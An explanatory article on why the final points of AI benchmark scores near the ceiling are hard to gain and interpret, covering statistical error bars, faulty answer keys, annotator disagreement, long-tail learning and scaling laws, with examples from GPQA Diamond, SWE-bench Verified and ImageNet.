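# Why the last few points of benchmark performance toward human level are hard to gain and hard to interpret

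## What a benchmark score can and cannot show near the top of its scale

An artificial intelligence benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run a system on the tasks, grade its responses and report a number, usually accuracy, the share of tasks the system got right. Because everyone uses the same tasks, readers can use the number to compare systems with each other and with people. The answer key is whatever determines whether a response is right. It can be a list of stored answers, a set of hidden software tests or a checking program.

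### A science test and a coding test

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", because the writers aimed for questions that a web search would not settle. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, reproduces one question. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist clearly tell them apart. The energy of a state that lasts only 10⁻⁹ seconds is uncertain by a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, so only the largest of the four options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is large enough.

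The answer key here is a list of letters. A program searches the response for a phrase such as "answer is (C)" and compares the letter with the key. The research group Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so a model that doesn't follow the format can score below the 25% expected from blind guessing.

SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the model receives a project's code and a user's report of a problem, and must edit the code to fix it. In one task, a function crashes when it reads the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The answer key is two groups of tests that the model never sees. One group failed before the original programmer's fix and passed after it. The other passed both before and after, and catches edits that break something else. The model earns the point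 only if its code passes both groups.

A score on such a test depends on more than the model. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's result on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its actions. The number of tasks can also vary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on Epoch's machines.

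A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the benchmark under stated conditions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes recruiting experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 78%. OpenAI added that this made o1 better than a PhD at some problems a PhD should be able to solve, but not more capable in all respects.

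SWE-bench Verified was released without a human baseline. Software developers estimated how long each fix would take (under 15 minutes for 196 tasks, over an hour for 45), but those estimates assume that the engineer finds the solution. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks but did not measure the actual percentage.

### Points, errors and ceilings

Near the top of the scale, accuracy and error rate give different impressions of the same progress. A system that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy cuts its errors from ten in a hundred to five, and one that improves from 98% to 99% cuts them from two to one. Both halve their errors, but the first gain looks five times as large on a chart of accuracy. The gain in points matters to someone counting extra tasks completed, and the halving matters to someone who has to find and repair the failures, but neither measures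 how much effort the improvement took.

Every accuracy scale stops at 100%. When many test-takers score near that maximum, their scores no longer show differences in ability, which is called a ceiling effect. If half a class gets full marks on an exam, the exam cannot rank those students.

The usable part of the scale may end even earlier because some items are broken. A broken item has wording or an answer key so faulty that the result can't show whether a system has the ability being tested. Errors and ambiguities in the answer key are called label noise. The noise ceiling is the highest score that still reflects real ability given these faults. A system that answers every item correctly loses roughly one percentage point for each percent of items with a wrong key.

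One of GPQA's makers estimated this ceiling in a post on New York University's website. Experts who tried each other's questions gave the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the makers found that the answering expert had admitted or described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%, which the post takes as the ceiling for the full, unfiltered set of questions. The Diamond questions had already passed a filter: either both experts answered correctly, or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Their ceiling therefore lies between 74% and 100%. The post's author guessed that few faulty questions had slipped through, but said this was only intuition.

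A system can score above the noise ceiling if it has learned a misconception common among question writers, because its wrong answers will then match their key. The NYU post predicts that models that pass the ceiling will do so this way. Predicting people's mistakes has some use, as the post notes, but it is a different skill from answering science questions correctly.

Irreducible error is error that no system could avoid, because the input does not determine the answer. OpenAI gives an example from the original SWE-bench, the larger collection from which the Verified set was drawn. A user reported that a library ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test accepted only code that produced a warning with exact wording, which the programmers had chosen in a discussion the model could not read. Skill would not help a model pass this test, though a lucky guess or a memory of the original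 fix might.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its ceiling and can no longer be told apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both conditions. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well short of the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, and a new kind of model may yet spread the scores out again. The definition leaves out human performance because models can pass the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another. In practice, the paper has to use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, which makes stagnation and saturation hard to separate. Of the 60 language benchmarks it examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation on its index. The paper notes that saturation can mean the task is solved, if the benchmark was valid.

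The top scores on GPQA Diamond are close to the maximum. On September 1, 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's list scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place are one and a half questions apart. (Vals AI uses two forms of prompt, which would explain the half question.) The company has stopped running the test on new models.

### How precisely 198 questions can measure

Suppose the 198 questions are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks marked simply right or wrong:

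SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, p(1 − p) is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

| Score on 198 questions | Wrong answers | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
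|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59 | 3.3 | 63.6% to 76.4% |
| 90% | 20 | 2.1 | 85.8% to 94.2% |
| 95% | 10 | 1.5 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| 97% | 6 | 1.2 | 94.6% to 99.4% |
| 99% | 2 | 0.7 | 97.6% to 100.4% |

Suppose one model scores 95% and another scores 97%. Miller's formula for combining two separate standard errors, the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a standard error of about 2.0 points for the difference. The scores would have to differ by 3.9 points, rather than two, for the confidence interval of their difference to exclude zero. By the same calculation, the leader on Vals AI's list cannot be statistically distinguished from any of the 23 models behind it, the lowest of which scored 90.91%.

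When both models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends a more precise method, which is to compare their results question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and this method cancels out that shared difficulty. Even so, it may not show that the 97% model is better. In the most favourable case, that model gets everything right that the 95% model does, plus four more questions. If the two were equally good, all four questions would favour the same model one time in eight. Statisticians usually want a probability of one in twenty or less before they rule out luck.

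The interval in the last row of the table runs past 100%, which is impossible. The formula behind it relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages over many independent draws approximately follow a bell curve, and that approximation is poor with only two wrong answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars of this kind are usually much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and they recommend other methods for benchmarks of that size. GPQA Diamond is that small, so the margins above are, if anything, too narrow.

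Asking each question several times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it cannot remove the luck of which questions ended up in the test. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond repeatedly on leading models of 2023 to 2025 and still had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points. Related questions increase the standard error because they carry less information than independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

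The standard error shrinks toward the top of the scale, as the table shows, but the differences of interest shrink faster. A benchmark needs roughly 23/e questions for a halving of the error rate e to just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, if one treats the two scores as independent. By the exact formula, detecting an improvement from 90% to 95% takes a little over 200 questions. Detecting one from 98% to 99%, which also halves the error rate, takes more than 1,100.

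*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### The claim, and four senses of "hard"

The claim examined here is that AI systems gain most of a benchmark's points quickly, but that the last few points before the top of the scale, or before the score that stands for human level, are harder to gain and harder to interpret. SWE-bench Verified seems to fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score a year later was 74.9%, and it rose only to 80.9% over the following six months. Those six points removed about a quarter of the remaining failures. OpenAI asked whether the failures that remained reflected the limits of the models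 or properties of the dataset, and much of the dispute is about that question.

The top of a benchmark's scale can be far from human level. On GPQA Diamond, the best models now score about 25 points above OpenAI's PhD-expert baseline, so approaching that baseline cannot be what makes the last five points hard to gain. Other tests have a human baseline close to 100%, or none at all.

"Hard" also has several meanings, and each needs its own evidence. It can mean slow in calendar time, which can be measured with dates and scores. On Vals AI's list, a model from February 2026 still ranked first on GPQA Diamond in September. It can also mean requiring a lot of resources. When OpenAI tested o1 on a mathematics exam for American high-school students, the model averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers.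 Those gains required a great deal of computation, but no new model or months of waiting.

The test itself may instead make the remaining points impossible to earn, if the answer key is wrong or the input does not settle the answer. Only inspecting the items can establish this. A gain may also be real but impossible to verify, as with a true improvement from 95% to 97% on 198 questions. This can happen even when the gain was easy to make. A developer could halve a model's errors in a month, at little expense, and be unable to prove it on the benchmark.

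Four explanations could account for the pattern, and more than one may apply to the same benchmark. Errors in the test may explain the missing points, since a system loses credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. The remaining cases may be rare and unlike one another, which leaves a system little to learn them from. There may be no fixed human level to approach, because human scores vary with who takes the test and the conditions they work under. Finally, the slowdown may come from the scoring scale, on which steady progress adds fewer and fewer points as accuracy nears 100%.

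## The view that the remaining errors belong to the test

As systems improve, they make fewer mistakes of their own, so wrong answer keys account for a growing share of the points they lose. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes this position on physics tests. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors, and the paper attributes only 19 to the models.

### How researchers found wrong labels

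The concern is older than today's language models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated the share of wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. One set contains 50 million drawings, too many to check by hand, so they used a method called confident learning to pick out suspicious labels.

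A model estimates how probable each label is for items it did not see in training. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often people confuse one class with another (they are more likely to label a tiger "cheetah" than "CD player"), and from this how many labels are wrong. It then flags that number of items, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers a different label. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample of the flagged items was reviewed. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

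The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten datasets, from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for the drawings. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000 test images, or nearly 6%. Experts also examined ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of the labels, which would bring the total closer to 20%. In more than half of those cases, the picture showed two of the listed objects, so the label was incomplete rather than false.

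Correcting the labels hardly changed how 34 image classifiers ranked on ImageNet as a whole, but it drastically changed how they ranked on the pictures whose labels had been wrong. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models were better at reproducing the labellers' systematic mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on a corrected test if the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose from about 3% to 9%.

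### What faulty keys do to a score

Let *a* be the share of questions a system truly answers correctly, *q* the share of questions with a faulty key, and *m* the chance that the system's answer matches a faulty key. If the faults are spread at random, the observed score is

s = a(1 − q) + qm

If a fraction q of the answer keys are faulty, a system that gets a fraction a of the other questions right scores a(1 − q) on those questions. It also gets undeserved credit of qm, where m is the fraction of faulty keys it matches. Suppose that 6% of the keys are faulty, as in the first estimate for ImageNet, and that the system never matches one.

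| True accuracy | Observed score | Recorded failures | Share of failures on faulty keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.6% | 15.4% | 39% |
| 95% | 89.3% | 10.7% | 56% |
| 98% | 92.1% | 7.9% | 76% |
| 99% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 86% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 6.0% | 100% |

A perfect system scores 94%. The key accounts for a minority of the failures of a system that is 90% accurate, and for nearly all the failures of one that is 99% accurate. (These shares are slightly generous to the system, which would have got a few of the badly keyed questions wrong under any key.)

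Faults spread at random can explain why scores stop short of 100%, but not why the last points below the 94% ceiling come slowly. Each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.94 points to the score, whether the system is at 50% or at 99%, and halving the true error rate always halves the distance to 94%. Progress slows only when measured against 100%. Raising true accuracy from 90% to 95% removes 31% of the recorded failures, while raising it from 98% to 99% removes 12%, although both halve the system's own errors.

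Faulty answer keys concentrated in the hard questions can also explain why a system's score rises more slowly near the top, even if its learning doesn't slow. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions, all with correct keys, and 20 hard ones, six of which have faulty keys, so the overall fault rate is 6%. A system that masters the easy questions first gains a full point for each of them, but then an average of only 0.7 points for each hard question it masters.

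How often a system matches faulty keys also matters when scores are close. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a reward model (a model trained to score other models' responses) that agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, against 38% for similar models. They suspect that it had trained on overlapping data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. On a test with 6% faulty keys, that difference would be worth 2.4 points. The top three models on the GPQA Diamond list described earlier are less than one point apart. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of systems that identify which meaning of a word is used in a sentence, makes the same point about its own field, that wrong labels start to decide the order of the leaders once they are within a point of each other.

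### Why hard questions collect faulty keys

To build a hard test, developers often run existing models on a pool of candidate questions and keep the ones the models fail. This removes easy questions unless their answer keys are wrong, in which case correct answers are marked as failures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates have wrong keys, and that the model used as a filter answers 95% of the sound questions correctly. It will fail about 48 of the 950 sound questions and all 50 of the faulty ones, so filtering raises the share of questions with wrong keys from 5% to 51%. With a better model that answers 99% correctly, the share rises to 84%.

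Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, whose test pictures people have relabelled twice since its release. The relationship is

θ = πc/f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, f is the share of all pictures that get through the filter, c is the share of mislabelled pictures that get through, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the pictures that remain. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo then kept only the pictures that all 66 classifiers in a panel got wrong. This left 3.8% of the pictures, and 61% of those had a wrong label. Putting these numbers into the formula shows that about a fifth of the mislabelled pictures got through, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the remaining pictures were what a test builder would want, namely correctly labelled pictures of a single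 object that no model recognised.

Even when few labels in the pool are wrong, many of the examples selected from it can be mislabelled. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, only 0.8% of the labels differ from the majority of human votes, but about half of the pictures that passed Guo's strictest filters were mislabelled, because the classifiers were so accurate that they rarely failed a correctly labelled picture.

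Careful selection can prevent this. ImageNet-A also consists of pictures that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear ones with a single object. One annotator checked a sample of these for Guo and found 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. The filter had also let the classifier choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Guo reran the filter, that restriction made it collect fewer errors than would be expected from a filter that strict.

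Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions, also included only questions that the models of the time failed. Checking such questions is harder than checking photographs. Reviewers for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a wrong or physically impossible reference answer in 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam. Other questions left out information that the answer depends on. One question about metal fatigue didn't give the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

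Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that few people can write and check such questions. In their model, a question separates the best systems most clearly when its difficulty is close to those systems' ability, so as systems improve, the useful questions are the hardest ones. These require someone who knows the subject, understands how AI systems fail and can settle an answer that other experts dispute. Ten thousand less expert workers, they say, cannot replace a hundred of these people. Their evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The bonus over workers' usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, and the company benefits if clients believe that this expertise is scarce. The pay data also don't measure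 how often answer keys are wrong. If the scarcity is real, though, it would help explain why wrong keys survive where filters concentrate them.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe how questions could become so hard that people can no longer verify the reference answers in practice, or tell a difficult question from an ambiguous one.

### When annotators disagree

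Some test items have no single right label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, where someone chose a label for an invalid reason such as carelessness or a misread instruction, from real variation, where the item is ambiguous or the question is subjective. It cites a study of two datasets in which people chose between AI responses. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Correcting the answer key can fix annotation errors but not differences in preference.

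Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, uses such disagreement to calculate how accurate a system could possibly be at naming the emotion in a text. Let p(y) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would give the text the label y. A system can do no better than to name the most likely label, so its error on that text is at least

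e = 1 − max p(y)

If 60% of annotators would label a text "surprise" and 40% "annoyance", any system scored against a random annotator's label will be wrong at least 40% of the time. Averaging this minimum error over all the texts gives the irreducible error for the dataset. Agreement between annotators can understate the best possible accuracy. Two random annotators would agree on this text only 52% of the time, but a system that always answered "surprise" would be right 60% of the time.

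The bound assumes that the key is one randomly chosen annotator's answer. If the key were the majority vote of a large group, it would almost always be "surprise", and the irreducible error on this text would nearly disappear. The bound also depends on who the annotators are, what instructions and context they receive, and which labels they can choose. It doesn't apply to a system that has information beyond the text.

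Irreducible error is also hard to estimate. GoEmotions, a dataset with 27 emotions and a neutral label, averages only 3.4 annotators per text. Three people can easily agree by chance, which hides real disagreement, while careless labelling makes disagreement look larger than it is. Inoshita's estimates of the irreducible share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible system, which Inoshita treats as a warning that the estimate is flawed. The only claim that passed all of the study's checks was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

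Part of the gap below 100% is therefore permanent for emotion labels, though nobody knows how much. The argument doesn't apply well to science and programming. A fully stated physics problem has one answer, whatever the annotators think, so when experts disagree about a physics problem, either someone has made a mistake or the question is missing information.

### Whether blaming the key excuses real failures

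In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) object that label noise has become a convenient excuse. When scores on a benchmark level off at around 90% to 95%, researchers attribute the remaining errors to noise and move on to a harder test without finding out whether the models could do the old tasks reliably.

To check, they cleaned samples of 15 older benchmarks, inspecting every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. On most of the benchmarks, noise accounted for more than half of the models' failures, which supports the view that the test is to blame. But the leading models of January 2025 also failed simple questions with correct keys. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly because "it got full of ink", and most of the models misidentified what "it" was. When asked which of two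 events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

Comparing the number of flawed questions with the number of errors also does not show that the flaws caused the errors. If 5% of a test's answer keys are faulty and a model gets 5% of the questions wrong, the two sets of questions may still differ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of flawed questions was larger than the models' reported error rate. The models must have received credit on some of the flawed questions, so some of their remaining errors could still be on sound ones.

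Current models also make mistakes of their own. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) used an AI judge to sort 5,552 wrong answers from 18 models and attributed about three-quarters of them to misreading an image. Many were near misses, such as a count off by one.

Those who blame the test can accept all of this. Ansari and colleagues list 45 questions that their strongest model still mostly missed after experts corrected the benchmarks. They claim that a low score does not show a lack of ability until someone has checked the questions. Their count of 19 model errors needs some care, however. On four of the six benchmarks, they checked only questions that one model got wrong on every attempt, and wrong answer keys are especially common among such questions.

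Researchers can also look for wrong keys without simply assuming that the models are right. On hard questions, stronger models agree with the key more often than weaker ones if it is correct, and less often if it is wrong. Land and Bikel searched for the second pattern in the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. An AI model that weighed the judgements of several others judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. The method cannot always distinguish a wrong key from a question that is too hard for even the best models.

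The failure of several models on the same question is, on its own, weaker evidence that the answer key is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed the multiple-choice questions for which at most one model's answer matched the key. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam and none in two other exams. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model could not see.

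Correcting an answer key can also take points away. ImageNet-Hard is a set of pictures that an earlier model could not classify no matter how the builders cropped them. Guo rescored part of it, accepting only objects that people had found in the picture. For the best model, 26% of the answers originally marked wrong became right, but 13% of those marked right became wrong because they named things that were not there. Its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

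Guo also looked at whether pictures remain hard once people have verified their labels. Both relabellings confirmed the original label and found no other listed object in 444 of the ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. A separate group of 36 models scored 22% on all the difficult pictures and 44% on the verified ones. Bad labels had made the pictures look harder than they were, but the models still got more than half of the verified ones wrong.

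## The view that the remaining cases are harder to learn

Some failures, like those on Guo's verified pictures, remain even when the answer key is right. One explanation is that systems learn the common cases first. The remaining cases are rare and unlike one another, so each further cut in the error rate is harder to achieve. If so, progress would slow near the top scores, even on a flawless benchmark.

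### A long tail of rare cases

In many collections of text and pictures, a few kinds of case are very common and many are rare. Under Zipf's law, the standard description of this pattern, the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i, so the hundredth kind appears a hundredth as often as the first. The rare kinds form the tail of the distribution. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports a similar pattern in board games, where the frequency of a position falls as a power of its rank.

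Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of case, and a system masters them in order of frequency.

| Kinds mastered | Share of all cases handled |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 50,000 | 100% |

The first thousand kinds are worth 66 points. The last 40,000 together are worth 14 points, or about a third of a point per thousand. A rare kind isn't necessarily hard to learn, but learning it improves the score very little.

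### Why a learner has to memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory. The theory concerns a learner that has n training examples and doesn't know how common each kind of example is. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky, and some of these combinations are rare. For many kinds, the learner cannot predict the right label until it has seen an example of that kind.

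Some kinds of case will appear in the training set only once. If such a kind is extremely rare, remembering its label hardly helps, because the kind will almost never come up again. If it makes up about one case in n, remembering the label lets the learner handle all of those cases and lowers its error by about 1/n. The learner can't tell from a single example how common its kind is, so to get close to the lowest possible error it has to memorise every example whose kind it has seen only once, including outliers and some examples with wrong labels.

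Feldman measures memorisation by comparing two training runs. An example's score is the probability that the model gives its label after training on the full set, minus the probability after training on the set without that example. The main theorem puts a price on failing to fit the rare examples:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

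Here τ is the average frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once. If p is the frequency of a kind, then

τ = E[p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

The chance that a kind appears exactly once is proportional to p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the fraction is an average of p that gives more weight to kinds likely to appear exactly once.

For 50,000 kinds under Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples, Feldman calculates that τ is about 0.47/n and that about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit these examples loses about 7 points of accuracy. Even the best possible learner, choosing among ten equally common labels, would be wrong about 15% of the time, because about 17% of new cases belong to kinds that never appeared in training and it can guess only a tenth of those correctly.

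More data helps, but how much depends on where the tail ends. By the same arithmetic, doubling the training set three times cuts the share of new cases that belong to unseen kinds from 17% to 12%, then 7%, then 3%. The third doubling removes a larger fraction of the remaining share than the first because the list ends at 50,000 kinds. With a long tail, each halving of the error continues to require much more data only if there are always rarer kinds to learn.

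Feldman's evidence includes models trained with differential privacy, a technique that prevents a model from memorising individual examples. On two sets of digit images, these models reached 98% and 82.7% accuracy, against 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without it, so they made about two and a half times as many mistakes. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because private training also adds random noise, which can harm learning in other ways.

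### From rare skills to a power law

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes learning in which there are always rarer skills or facts left to learn. It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills or facts, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. It also assumes that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the k-th quantum in that order is useful on a share of cases proportional to k^−(s+1), for some constant s above zero.

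Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a language model, it is high when the model gave the correct next word a low probability. Once a network has learned n quanta, its remaining loss comes from the cases that need one of the others. The frequencies of the quanta after the n-th sum to a total proportional to n^−s, so the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of n.

With s = 0.4, halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.4), or 5.7, times as many quanta. If every quantum takes up the same space, the network must be 5.7 times as large. The training data must grow even more, 11-fold by the model's formula, because the network needs some minimum number of examples of each quantum and rarer quanta appear less often.

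Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to tell whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. The networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, but the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Most of their loss comes from a minority of words that they predict very badly, as a long tail would produce. But predictions of most individual words improved gradually as models grew, not in one jump. Michaud and colleagues allow that learning may be a smooth process with no separate quanta underneath. When they tried to measure the frequencies of the quanta directly, they got an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the theory's prediction of 1.08. *Physics of Skill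 Learning* (2025) adds that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

### What each halving costs

The same kind of curve can describe a benchmark's error rate. Let C be the training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system. Suppose that

error = kC^(−α) + E∞

where k and α are constants and E∞ is the irreducible error. To halve the first term, a developer must multiply the compute by 2^(1/α). If α is 0.3, that is about ten. The table follows a system that starts at 90% accuracy, with no irreducible error and then with 2%.

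| Training compute | Accuracy, no irreducible error | Gain in points | Accuracy, 2% irreducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 5 | 94% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 97% |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly halves the error, so accuracy rises from 90% by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% takes 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,000 times the compute. If the training run that reached 90% cost $1 million, the run that reaches 95% costs $10 million and the one that reaches 98.75% costs $1 billion.

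Without irreducible error, each halving of the error rate multiplies the compute required by the same factor. With an irreducible error of 2%, the factor rises with each halving. Cutting the total error from 10% to 5% takes 26 times the compute, cutting it from 5% to 2.5% takes a further 390 times as much, and no amount of compute brings it to 1.25%. Faulty answer keys have the same effect if a system cannot match them, so even a modest share of them makes genuine progress seem to require far more compute than it does.

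The compute needed for a halving depends heavily on α. A halving takes four times the compute when α is 0.5 and about a thousand times when α is 0.1.

### Measured exponents, and where the curves bend

The value of 0.3 is an illustration. Published exponents vary widely, and many describe loss or the effect of something other than compute. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for how language-model loss falls with model size. At that rate, each halving of the loss would take 4,200 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, quotes 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for training data, but these apply only to the part of the loss above an irreducible minimum. For image models, *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) found a data exponent of about 0.65.

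In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted benchmark scores directly. After adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing, they found that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of training compute across twelve benchmarks. When accuracy is high, this quantity is almost equal to the error rate (at 95% accuracy, it is 0.051 and the error rate is 0.05), so the error rate also falls as a power of compute. The exponent differs between benchmarks and may depend on how developers train the model.

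Their curves predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute to within two points on average. An error of that size is small at 60% accuracy but large at 97%. Judging by the errors they report, the larger models averaged above 90% on only one of the twelve benchmarks, a set of science questions, so the fits provide little evidence about the last few points.

Image recognition provides a longer curve. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained image models of many sizes, gave each one ten labelled pictures per ImageNet class, and measured its errors. Their published figures allow a rough estimate of the exponent at different points on the curve.

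| Relative training compute | Error rate | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | |
| 12 | 23.2% | 0.16 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 0.13 |
| 1,150 | 15.1% | 0.05 |

The curve bends, with each increase in compute reducing error by less than a simple power law would predict. Zhai and colleagues account for this by adding a constant, as in the formula above. For example, subtracting 13 points from every error rate leaves a remainder that falls from 21.0 to 2.1 while compute grows 1,150-fold, giving an exponent of about 0.33. Four figures are too few to tell whether the exponent is falling or the error is approaching a floor. The difference matters when extending the curve, because a floor rules out gains that would still be possible under a small exponent, though only with much more compute.

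### When the prompt does not determine the answer

Majumdar's main theorem concerns limits that more compute cannot remove. Let X be the prompt and Y the correct output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the amount of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

If the answer is one of eight equally likely options, there are three bits of uncertainty. A prompt that narrows the options to two supplies two of those bits, so R*, the share of the information that the prompt supplies, is two thirds. R* differs from accuracy, since the best possible guess would be right half the time.

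The proof relies on the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message cannot add information to it. A model's only input is the prompt, so its output cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the prompt does, whatever the model's design or size.

Majumdar divides the missing information into a resolvable part, which someone could supply, and a subjective part, which has no fixed value. The exact warning text missing from the SWE-bench task about the "copy" setting is resolvable, while a story's quality is subjective when it depends on the reader. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs are missing neither kind of information, so their ceiling is 100%. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the last points on a sound mathematics or programming test are unattainable.

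Majumdar also found that on the mathematics benchmarks where the leading models had similar scores, the best scores were all nearly perfect, while on most writing benchmarks the leaders had similar scores well below the maximum. One would expect this from the theorem, although the way graders score writing could also hold down the writing scores.

Majumdar also derives a power law for loss, in which whichever is scarcer, model size or training data, limits progress. This derivation requires stronger assumptions, namely that the patterns shared across training tasks already follow power laws and that learning from data proceeds as it does in kernel ridge regression, a much simpler statistical method. Like Michaud and colleagues' derivation, it connects one power law to another, but it doesn't establish that real benchmarks must follow either.

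### The march of nines

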